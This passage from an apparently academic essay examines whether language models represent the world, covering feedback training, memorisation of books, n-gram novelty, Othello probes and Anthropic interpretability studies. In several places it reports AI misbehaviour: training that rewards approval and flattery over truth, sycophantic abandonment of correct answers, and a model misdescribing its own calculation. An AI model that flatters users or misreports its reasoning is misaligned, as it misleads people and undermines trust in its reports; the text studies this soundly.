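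Coelho Mollo and Millière don't go that far. They compare a model's states to edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, which represent edges but know nothing about them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. If the argument for grounding works, it refutes the claim that readers supply all the meaning in a model's output, but leaves open whether the model understands any of it.

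### Truth or approval

The example assumed that the raters knew the right answers about rivers. Suppose they also compare two answers about the capital of Turkey and, without looking it up, prefer "Istanbul" to "Ankara". Training then reduces the influence of a state that tracks the truth and increases the influence of one that tracks what people tend to believe. The two states would have had identical values on Vienna and Cologne. If raters are right about 90 pairs in every 100, training increases the truth-tracking state's influence 90 times and reduces it 10 times, but it increases the belief-tracking state's influence all 100 times.

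Here the comparison with the frog starts to work against the argument. No frog ever got a meal from a pellet, so pellets can't explain why the detector survived. But a model gets the same reward for a convincing falsehood as for a truth. Every time training strengthened the state, raters had approved of the output, but the output was true only when they had judged it correctly. By the theory's own reasoning, the state's function would seem to be to track approval.

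*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that the states of pretrained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can alter both the text and the ratings as they like, so nothing guarantees that a model's states keep representing the world. This worry has some basis in practice, since the Claude 2 reward model sometimes scored a persuasive misconception above a correction that explained the mistake.

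One can reply that the objection would also apply to children, who learn words from adults who correct them and are sometimes wrong. Nobody concludes that a child's word "whale" is about what her parents believe to be whales. But the child can eventually see a whale, or read a book her parents haven't read, and find out that her parents were mistaken. A model in training has no second source like this unless its developers provide one.

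Whether feedback trains a model to track truth or only approval depends on how a company collects its ratings. When raters check each claim against reliable sources, their approval usually matches the truth, and the case that the model tracks truth is much stronger. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to domains in which the training emphasised accuracy. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they also allow that a model's states may represent things that match no human concept. One possibility is a blend of truth, plausibility and courtesy.

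Researchers could test whether feedback selects a state for tracking the truth by finding a state in the model that separates true from false statements, then checking how it classifies common misconceptions before and after feedback training. If it classified them as true, it would be tracking what people believe. A higher score on a test of facts wouldn't be enough evidence, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved a great deal with random rewards, which can't have selected any state for tracking the truth.

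Automatic checks remove the rater from the process. Whether a program passes its tests does not depend on how convincing it looks, so training on the result selects for states in the model that carry information about what the program does. But such checks cover little beyond code and mathematics. An automatic check on a question about Turkey would compare the answer with a list that somebody wrote, so it would still rely on human judgement, made earlier. Physical tasks are another source of feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what the system perceives and does with whether it succeeds.

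In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that training a model on feedback is no different in principle from tuning an industrial controller, because people decide what counts as success in both cases. But a trait can have a function even if people selected it. Shepherds bred sheepdogs by keeping the puppies they liked, and a sheepdog's responses still concern sheep rather than shepherds. The analogy is imperfect, because the shepherds watched the dogs with actual sheep, whereas raters usually see only the text.

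### Whether so short a stage can matter so much

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that fine-tuning isn't what makes today's models impressive, and finds it odd that "a relatively marginal procedure" could determine whether a model's words are about anything. InstructGPT's fine-tuning was tiny compared with GPT-3's pretraining. Both models could produce the sentence "The capital of France is Paris," and it would be strange if only one model's sentence were about France.

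Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how well a system performs doesn't determine whether its states have meaning, since a simple animal can have meaningful states and a complicated machine can lack them. This addresses the point about performance but not the one about the two identical sentences. For that they need their second, more tentative argument, that pretraining alone can sometimes link a model's words to the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by storing the descriptions. Training would then favour states that track it. Their main evidence comes from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. They expect the argument to hold only in limited domains, because ordinary text mostly lacks the fixed rules and pieces of a game.

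The second argument would make the dispute over raters less important, but it has a similar problem. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Records of legal Othello moves always match the state of the board, but writing about capital cities sometimes gets the facts wrong.

### A past without present contact

A frog's fly detector works properly only when light from a real fly reaches the frog's eye. When someone asks a language model about Vienna, the model receives no such signal from the city and has only the prompt and its trained weights to work from.

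On the selection theory, a model's internal state can still be about something in the world after training ends, because their past connection is enough. In the same way, a person can think about a cinema that closed thirty years ago. Suppose a city elects a new mayor after a model's training has ended. The state that made the model give the old mayor's name is still about the city but now represents it wrongly, much as a frog's fly detector misrepresents pellets in a laboratory. The model can't detect the change unless a user or a search tool puts the news into its input.

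Because this account relies on history, two identical networks can differ in whether their states refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose randomly set weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. They call it Swamp LLM, after the philosophers' story of a lightning bolt that creates a perfect copy of a man in a swamp. The two networks would give the same probabilities for every input, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the accidental network's states refer to nothing, because nothing selected them. A little further training would begin to give those states functions.

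Piantadosi and Hill would have to disagree, because they locate meaning in internal relations, which are the same in both networks. Someone who thinks that meaning should help explain what a system does will probably side with them, since the history makes no difference to any answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that meaning instead explains why the states are there and which answers count as mistakes. The case also means that nobody could tell whether a model's states refer without knowing how the model was trained.

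Some theories of representation don't rely on selection. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey several leading theories, including some that require a state to carry information and others that require its structure to mirror what it represents. They conclude that, on these theories, there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. A reader who rejects the argument from feedback can therefore still accept its conclusion, though most of the support would then have to come from studies of the models' internal states. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the whole approach. On this view, living organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them, and even very simple minds do this without representations.

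### What listeners' reactions add

An internal state can be about the Danube even if no one is trying to tell anyone about it. In 2021 Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Companies now train models on listeners' reactions, including clicks on a thumbs-up button, so the remark may no longer apply.

Feedback does involve someone who reads and reacts to a model's words, but it doesn't follow that the model has thoughts to share. A news site can show readers several versions of a headline and let a program keep the one that gets the most clicks. Readers' reactions then determine which headline the site keeps, but few people would say that the program wants to tell them something.

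The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of what else communication requires, and Leighton sets out its three parts. Someone who shouts "Fire!" in a theatre intends the audience to believe that there is a fire, to recognise this intention, and to believe there is a fire partly because they recognise it. Feedback training has some bearing on the first part, since it favours outputs that have a certain effect on readers, but it does so regardless of how the effect comes about. For example, flattery earns approval whether or not the user recognises an intention behind it, and is generally more effective when they don't.

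Leighton warns against confusing different senses of "intention": communicative intentions in Grice's sense, ordinary plans, and what philosophers call "intentionality", the property of being about something. The argument from selection concerns only intentionality, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expressly set communicative intent aside. Leighton thinks models take part in language without communicative intentions, because they adjust and repair what they produce when people challenge it. He calls this being responsive to norms, and contrasts it with owning them, which means treating one's claims as commitments that one can be held to. The experiments on sycophancy complicate the claim that models are responsive to norms, since a speaker who followed a norm of truth would not give up a correct answer merely because a user objected.

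Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and two colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. In one of their examples, the game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot can answer the questions without having settled on any object, and if the user has it produce its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. On this account, the intention to tell the user something belongs to the character, as a wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet. Feedback training would make a model play one character, the helpful assistant, much more consistently, but it wouldn't turn that character into a person. The comparison is imperfect because an actor who plays Hamlet has intentions of his own.

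The philosopher Reto Gubelmann denies that language models use language. In a 2024 article, he argued that using language is nearly always a way of acting, that acting requires intentions, and that only autonomous organisms have intentions. A language model, in his view, is a mechanism that serves other people's purposes, though he left open that later systems might qualify. His argument fits a difference between models and animals that is easy to miss in the selection theory. A frog whose prey detector fails goes hungry, but when a model's answer gets a low score, training changes its weights, and it is hard to say that the model has lost anything. A person who makes a promise or a claim puts their reputation at risk, and some philosophers think this risk is part of what makes it a promise or a claim.

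Whether stakes are necessary is a question about speech acts, and more feedback of the present kind won't answer it. Feedback does, however, make a model's apparent intention to communicate less useful as evidence that it has one. People readily sense an intention behind fluent replies, and Freire and colleagues point out that better performance in conversation may strengthen that impression without showing that it is warranted. Raters tend to reward replies that seem attentive and sincere, so a model trained on their choices will seem to want to communicate whether or not it wants anything.

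## How much of the output is copied

The most literal form of the charge is that a language model copies pieces of its training text. Researchers can test this without settling what the words mean if they have the model's weights or can search its training text.

Suppose the training text contains "The milk is off, so buy some on your way home." A model that writes the same sentence has copied it verbatim. "The milk's off, so get some on your way home" is a near copy. "The bread is off, so call me on your way home" is a recombination, a new sentence that reuses "is off, so" and "on your way home".

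Verbatim and near copying matter most in court. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes lawsuits in which authors call models giant copy machines and companies reply that models contain only statistical correlations. Copying matters less in the dispute over meaning, because the 2021 definition of a stochastic parrot also covers models that recombine text. People who think models learn meaning accept that models, like people, recombine words, but they still have to rule out that a good answer was simply stored.

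### Passages a model can complete

The usual test gives a model the beginning of a passage from its training text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, a public text collection. A passage counted as extractable if the model, always choosing its most likely token, reproduced the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly.

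A correct continuation doesn't prove memorisation, since any competent model can continue a list of numbers. GPT-2 therefore served as a comparison, because it had trained on different web text. Given the same prompts, it completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

Models completed more passages from their training data when the model was larger, the passage was repeated more often in the data, or the prompt was longer. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share completed. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. These percentages are high because the sample deliberately included many repeated passages. In a random sample with prompts of about 950 tokens, the largest model completed 7% and GPT-2 completed 2%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least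 1% of the Pile could be extracted from the largest model but not from GPT-2.

Repetition in the training data has the clearest practical consequences for copying. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained models to fill gaps in text, using a collection in which they had planted repeated book excerpts. Verbatim extraction rose roughly in line with the number of repetitions. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original collection, a model trained on a deduplicated version memorised 1.2%, compared with 3.6% without deduplication.

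*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that the code models memorise is often boilerplate, the standard text that programmers paste into many files. The paper also questions whether a strict word-for-word test is a robust definition of memorisation.

### Famous books and the rest

An average over a whole collection can hide the fact that a model has memorised an entire book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested 14 models with public weights on 200 individual books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that developers had used to train several of the models.

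They moved through each book ten characters at a time and took a 100-token passage at each position. The first 50 tokens served as the prompt. From the model's probabilities they calculated how likely it was to produce exactly the next 50:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, $p$ would be only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. As a check, they ran the Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold, and in one novel none reached even $10^{-13}$%.

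The table gives the share of two books' text that falls inside at least one passage with the stated probability or higher. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta.

| Model | Book | 1% or higher | 10% or higher | 50% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
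| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had also memorised essentially all of *1984*. But only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from the model, and for most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text was extractable even at the lowest threshold. Half the books were a random sample, but the rest included bestsellers and works by authors in the lawsuit, so the 200 together don't show how common memorisation is across Books3.

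Fame probably matters because famous text is repeated across the web. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain well-known quotations. Memorisation also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% and 6%. The share of *Beloved* that could be extracted also depended on the prompt, rising from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800.

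Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly the whole of the first Harry Potter book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. For that model and that book, the charge of copying is correct. This doesn't mean the model's other output is copied too, just as knowing a poem by heart doesn't mean a person is always reciting. One way to estimate how much of the other output could be copied is to work out how much text the weights can store.

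### What fits in the weights

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization by training small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only store them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so recording one takes $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, identifying it takes only 1 more bit, so the model must have stored the other 10.

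As the researchers added data, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million weights stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 of the 64-token sequences. The GPT-style models they tested could store about 3.6 bits per weight.

Now take a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the sizes Morris and colleagues give for one recent model. If the same rate holds, its capacity is 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread over the training text, that is

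$$\frac{8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.002 \text{ bits per token}$$

If storing a token of ordinary English takes 3 bits, since much of each sentence is predictable from the rest, the weights could hold 9.6 billion tokens, or 0.06% of the training text, with no room for anything else. A novel of 100,000 tokens would need 300,000 bits, about 0.001% of the capacity. A model can therefore store many entire novels and still hold almost none of its training text.

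Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per weight comes from models with at most 20 million weights, and it depends on the method used. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a related test with random labels and got about 0.78 bits per weight. Even at ten times Morris and colleagues' estimate, the 8-billion-weight model could store only 0.6% of its training text.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, with duplicates removed, and found that the models memorised small collections in full. Once a collection exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to do better on unseen text. With enough data, it completed passages from its training text no more often than other passages, so its remaining successes came from general skill at prediction. The results on Harry Potter are consistent with this, because the web contains many copies and quotations of that book,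 whereas the text in this experiment had no such repetition.

### Copying after feedback training

In RLHF, raters' comparisons reach the language model only as scores, so it should memorise little of what the raters saw. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, confirmed this for small Google models that complete code. They counted near copies as well as exact ones, and excluded any that a model without the relevant training data also produced. The models rarely memorised data used to train the reward model, but memorised more when trained directly on comparisons, using a method related to DPO. After RLHF, the models still retained most of the examples they had memorised during supervised fine-tuning.

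However, further training can reduce copying. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) trained two Pythia models on text the models had generated, with no reward. At the higher of two learning rates, the number of extractable passages fell sharply in both, and the larger model also became more capable, which rehearsing memorised text can't explain.

Training on checked answers can cause a different kind of memorisation. The group-relative rule rewards whole attempts, including any false statements made on the way to a correct answer. A model might correctly name Mount Everest as the highest mountain after first placing it in Arizona. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on factual questions, collected false statements from rewarded attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question. Later versions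 of the models chose the false statement more often, by an average of 4.83 percentage points. For false statements the models had made about questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. Whether the model had retracted the statement within the same attempt made almost no difference.

The effect is modest, and choosing a false option from a list is easier than producing one unprompted. Another language model also classified which statements were false. Still, the model produced these statements itself rather than copying them from a document, and training on the reward reinforced them.

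### How much is new

The opposite measurement is n-gram novelty, the share of word or token sequences of a given length in a model's output that do not occur in its training text. In 2024 William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar built an index that can measure it for sequences of any length. As an example, the sentence about bread can serve as the output and the sentence about milk as the entire training text.

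| Length in words | Sequences in the output | New sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| 2 | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| 3 | 9 | 6 (67%) |
| 4 | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| 5 | 7 | 7 (100%) |

Swapping a few words can make every five-word sequence in a sentence new. A high share of new long sequences is therefore weak evidence against the charge that models only repeat statistical patterns, especially since any collection of text contains at most a tiny fraction of the possible long sequences. Novelty also depends on how the program picks tokens. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Thomas McCoy and others that random sampling produces more new sequences.

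In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech checked the output of three base models against their complete training data. For each kind of prompt, they generated 10,000 texts of up to 256 tokens and looked for stretches of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in the training data.

| Prompt | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
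| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence close to the training material | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

Neither kind of sentence prompt appeared in the training data. In the outputs generated from them, the longest stretch that matched the training data averaged between 13 and 18 tokens. If an output's longest match is 15 tokens, every sequence of 16 or more tokens in it is new. Some overlap is unavoidable in any writing. Even the prompts, which were much shorter than the outputs, shared stretches averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens with the training data.

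The 41.4% comes from OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, when it was given no text to start from. Of 100 matching outputs the researchers inspected, 72 were coding exercises or other code. The other models mostly reproduced licences, templates and old newspaper notices. No single copying rate describes a model, because the rate depends heavily on the input. Barmina and colleagues did not test chat assistants, and they expect that later training could raise or lower the rates.

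### Tracing an answer to its sources

When the training data are public, anyone can look up where a phrase occurs. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of the Allen Institute's earlier models with all 4.6 trillion tokens of that model's training data in about 4.5 seconds. The tool highlights the longest and most unusual phrases that also occur in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. In a Tolkien-style story, it traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

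OLMoTrace finds only exact matches, so it can miss near copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in pieces of code and found that the tool then struggled to identify the source of anything longer than about 15 tokens. The rate of exact matches can therefore be low even when a person would notice the copying at once.

A match can also suggest more copying than took place. When the model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, OLMoTrace found one of its steps, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the data from the later stages of training. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document need not have caused the output, and this calculation would look much the same in anyone's solution. Even if the model copied the line, it still had to select it from many other stored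 calculations and put it where it was needed. A search of the training data can't show how it did that. The model might have relied on similar wording in problems it had seen, or on some internal record of what this problem required.

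## Whether models represent what the text is about

To find out whether a model represents what a text describes, researchers study the vectors it computes while processing the text. They need different tools to test whether these vectors contain information about the subject and whether the model uses that information to choose its next token.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off the network's activity. Millière and Buckner give the example of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Researchers run the network on many sentences for which they know the answer, and record a vector, $x$, from one layer for each sentence. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ for each possible answer and turns the sums into probabilities:

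$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights, $W$, not the network's. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the network's activity contains information about number.

A probe's success proves little by itself, because the network may not use the information the probe finds. The wear on a car's tyres carries information about how far the car has travelled, but nothing in the car uses that information. A probe with many weights may also calculate the property itself from traces of the input. Or a probe may detect something that only tends to accompany the property. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements.

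Researchers intervene to test whether the network uses the information. They change its activity partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run and see whether the output changes as expected. For example, when they erase information about grammatical number, models get worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

### A network that saw only lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied both tools to a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, which can happen to the same disc many times in a game.

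The network, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied when the game begins. It learned to predict the next token in 20 million games of random legal moves. Nobody gave it the rules, and the data included no statement that there is a board, that discs have colours or that C4 lies next to C5.

In games the model had not seen, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

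They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They also tried a network trained on championship games, and a nonlinear probe, which is a small two-layer network. The table gives the lowest error rate each probe reached in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
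| trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Probes on the untrained network do better than that because even random weights pass on some information about which squares the moves named. On the untrained network, the nonlinear probe does hardly better than the linear one, so it can't work out the board by itself.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed why the linear probes had failed. The first team had trained them to classify discs as black or white, but the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy.

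A linear probe can miss information in a network because researchers looked for it in the wrong terms. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $b$ be 1 if Black is about to move and 0 if White is. The disc is black when $m$ and $b$ are equal. To detect this, a linear probe would need a score $w_1 m + w_2 b + c$ that is positive when they are equal and negative when they differ. But the scores for the two equal cases and the scores for the two unequal cases have the same total, $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, which can't be both positive and negative. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing.

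### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses its record of the board, Li and colleagues picked a square and changed the network's activity until the nonlinear probe's output for that square was a different colour. They repeated the change in several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise use earlier board information that the edit had not changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If $N$ moves were legal, they took the $N$ most probable predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

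Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of change by simply adding the probe's vector for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity. They could also remove a disc by adding the vector for "empty". The table's middle column gives the errors when the network's original predictions are judged against the altered board.

| Change to the board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
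| changing a disc's colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| the same, on boards that no legal game can produce | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| changing a disc's colour by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| removing a disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every illegal move in the top $N$ pushes out a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 errors per board means that the network got at most 6 boards in 100 wrong. The results on the impossible boards are the hardest to explain as recall, because the predictions still followed the rules even though no game in the training data could have led to those boards.

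Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. The different models had learned similar features, so the result doesn't depend on one small network.

### What a board game can show about language

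A list of moves is form in Bender and Koller's sense, and the network recovered a structure that is only implicit in it. This counts against their claim that one side of a relation reveals nothing about the other. The order of the moves depends on the state of the board, so it contains information about the board.

But a mirror image of our board, with the labels moved along with their squares, would produce exactly the same list for every game. The network therefore could not learn from the lists whether column A is on the left or the right, however much it trained. A probe matches an internal state to the square A4 on a real board because the researchers knew which square that was and trained the probe accordingly.

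Othello is also an unusually favourable case. The list of moves fixes the position, every move really took place, and the rules never change. An ordinary sentence such as "The milk is off" leaves open which carton the writer means and how much is left, and the writer may be mistaken. People also choose what to write about, whereas the random games covered the possibilities without any purpose. The network trained on championship games, whose players were trying to win, had a much less accurate record of the board. That may be partly because it had only about 110,000 games to learn from. However, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later found the same contrast between purposeful and random data in another domain.

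### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language itself is harder to study, because researchers have no complete list of the facts a text might depend on. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for parts of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced others on a given prompt, then changed features in the real model to check their findings.

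In one experiment, the model had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", and the words before it changed to fit.

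This result is a good counterexample to the inference that a model trained to predict one token at a time can't prepare for anything beyond the next one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye relied on something like that inference when they argued that a model would at most intend to predict the next token. But the result doesn't establish that the model intends anything. The model could also be representing "rabbit" as a word rather than as an animal, since a rhyme depends on sound and spelling, which are matters of form.

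The same study looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. The estimate didn't have to be exact, because 95 is the only number in the nineties that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1.

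The model's explanation, unlike its calculation, matches what people write about addition. A critic can fairly say that the model repeated a familiar explanation. The calculation is harder to dismiss this way, because it is a general method that works for sums that were not in the model's training data. The example also shows that a model's explanation of how it works is poor evidence of how it actually works.

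The researchers found satisfying explanations for only a minority of the prompts they tried, and they found them by tracing a stand-in for the model rather than the model itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained on feedback, so we can't tell from the study whether training on text alone would have produced these mechanisms.

### Words the model is disposed to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, and looked for internal states that dispose a model to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it.

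A small change to the activity in a middle layer changes the activity in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The researchers measured this effect for each layer $\ell$ and averaged it over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or any later one. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. The researchers multiply an activity vector by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into token scores, as the network does in its last step. This gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say. They call this tool the Jacobian lens.

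The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and when they replaced its vector with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This result is partly built in, since the lens is designed to find activity that affects what the model says. In a more informative comparison, they split the activity associated with a concept into a part made of at most 16 word vectors from the lens and a remainder. The word vectors accounted for only about 6 or 7% of the variance, yet swapping that part brought the substitute word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a change of equal size to the remainder.

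In another test, the model had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out $3^2 - 2$. The lens showed "nine" in some middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model was writing only about the painting. This is evidence against the idea that a model's activity concerns only which word comes next in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed all such word vectors. The model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. If this result holds up, fluent language depends much less on these vectors than reasoning does, and sceptics are right that fluency is weak evidence of anything deeper.

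The method detects mainly concepts that correspond to a single token, gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and by the researchers' own account captures the underlying structure only approximately. It also describes internal states by the words they lead to. If a state makes the model more likely to write "orange", the method can't show whether the state represents the fruit or is only connected with the word. The researchers compare these states to what neuroscientists call a global workspace, a store of information that many processes in the brain can use, but they take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

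### Good directions from a poor map

A model can also do a task nearly perfectly without a coherent picture of what the task is about. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random will make a legal move on more than 99% of boards, because columns are rarely full. A high share of legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the board.

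The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. Each network was trained on sequences that gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-east. Some networks were trained on the shortest routes, some on slightly varied shortest routes and others on random walks through the streets. For new pairs of places, the shortest-route network found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

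Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated places consistently. If two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes end in different situations, and a continuation is possible after only one of them, the network should allow it after that route alone. A perfect score on each test in the table is 1.

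| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same situation, same continuations | Different situations told apart (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| varied shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probe results look good for all three networks, which shows again how little they prove.

The researchers then tested the networks with detours, replacing some turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. When they replaced 1% of the turns, the share of valid rides from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%. At 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid rides 93% of the time when they replaced half of its turns.

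Even that network seemed to have a poor map. Vafa and colleagues had it produce thousands of rides and tried to draw a street map that would fit them all. The map needed streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct rides, at the same rate at which the network made errors. The map drawn from those rides looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

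They found similar results with Othello and seating puzzles. The Othello network trained on championship games failed their consistency tests, while the one trained on random games did well. GPT-4 solved all the simple seating puzzles, but scored only 0.21 when they tested whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 is an old model now, but any model could in principle solve a puzzle without representing it consistently.

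In 2025 *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, asked the same question about physics. They trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. Newton's law of gravity explains such orbits with one formula, in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

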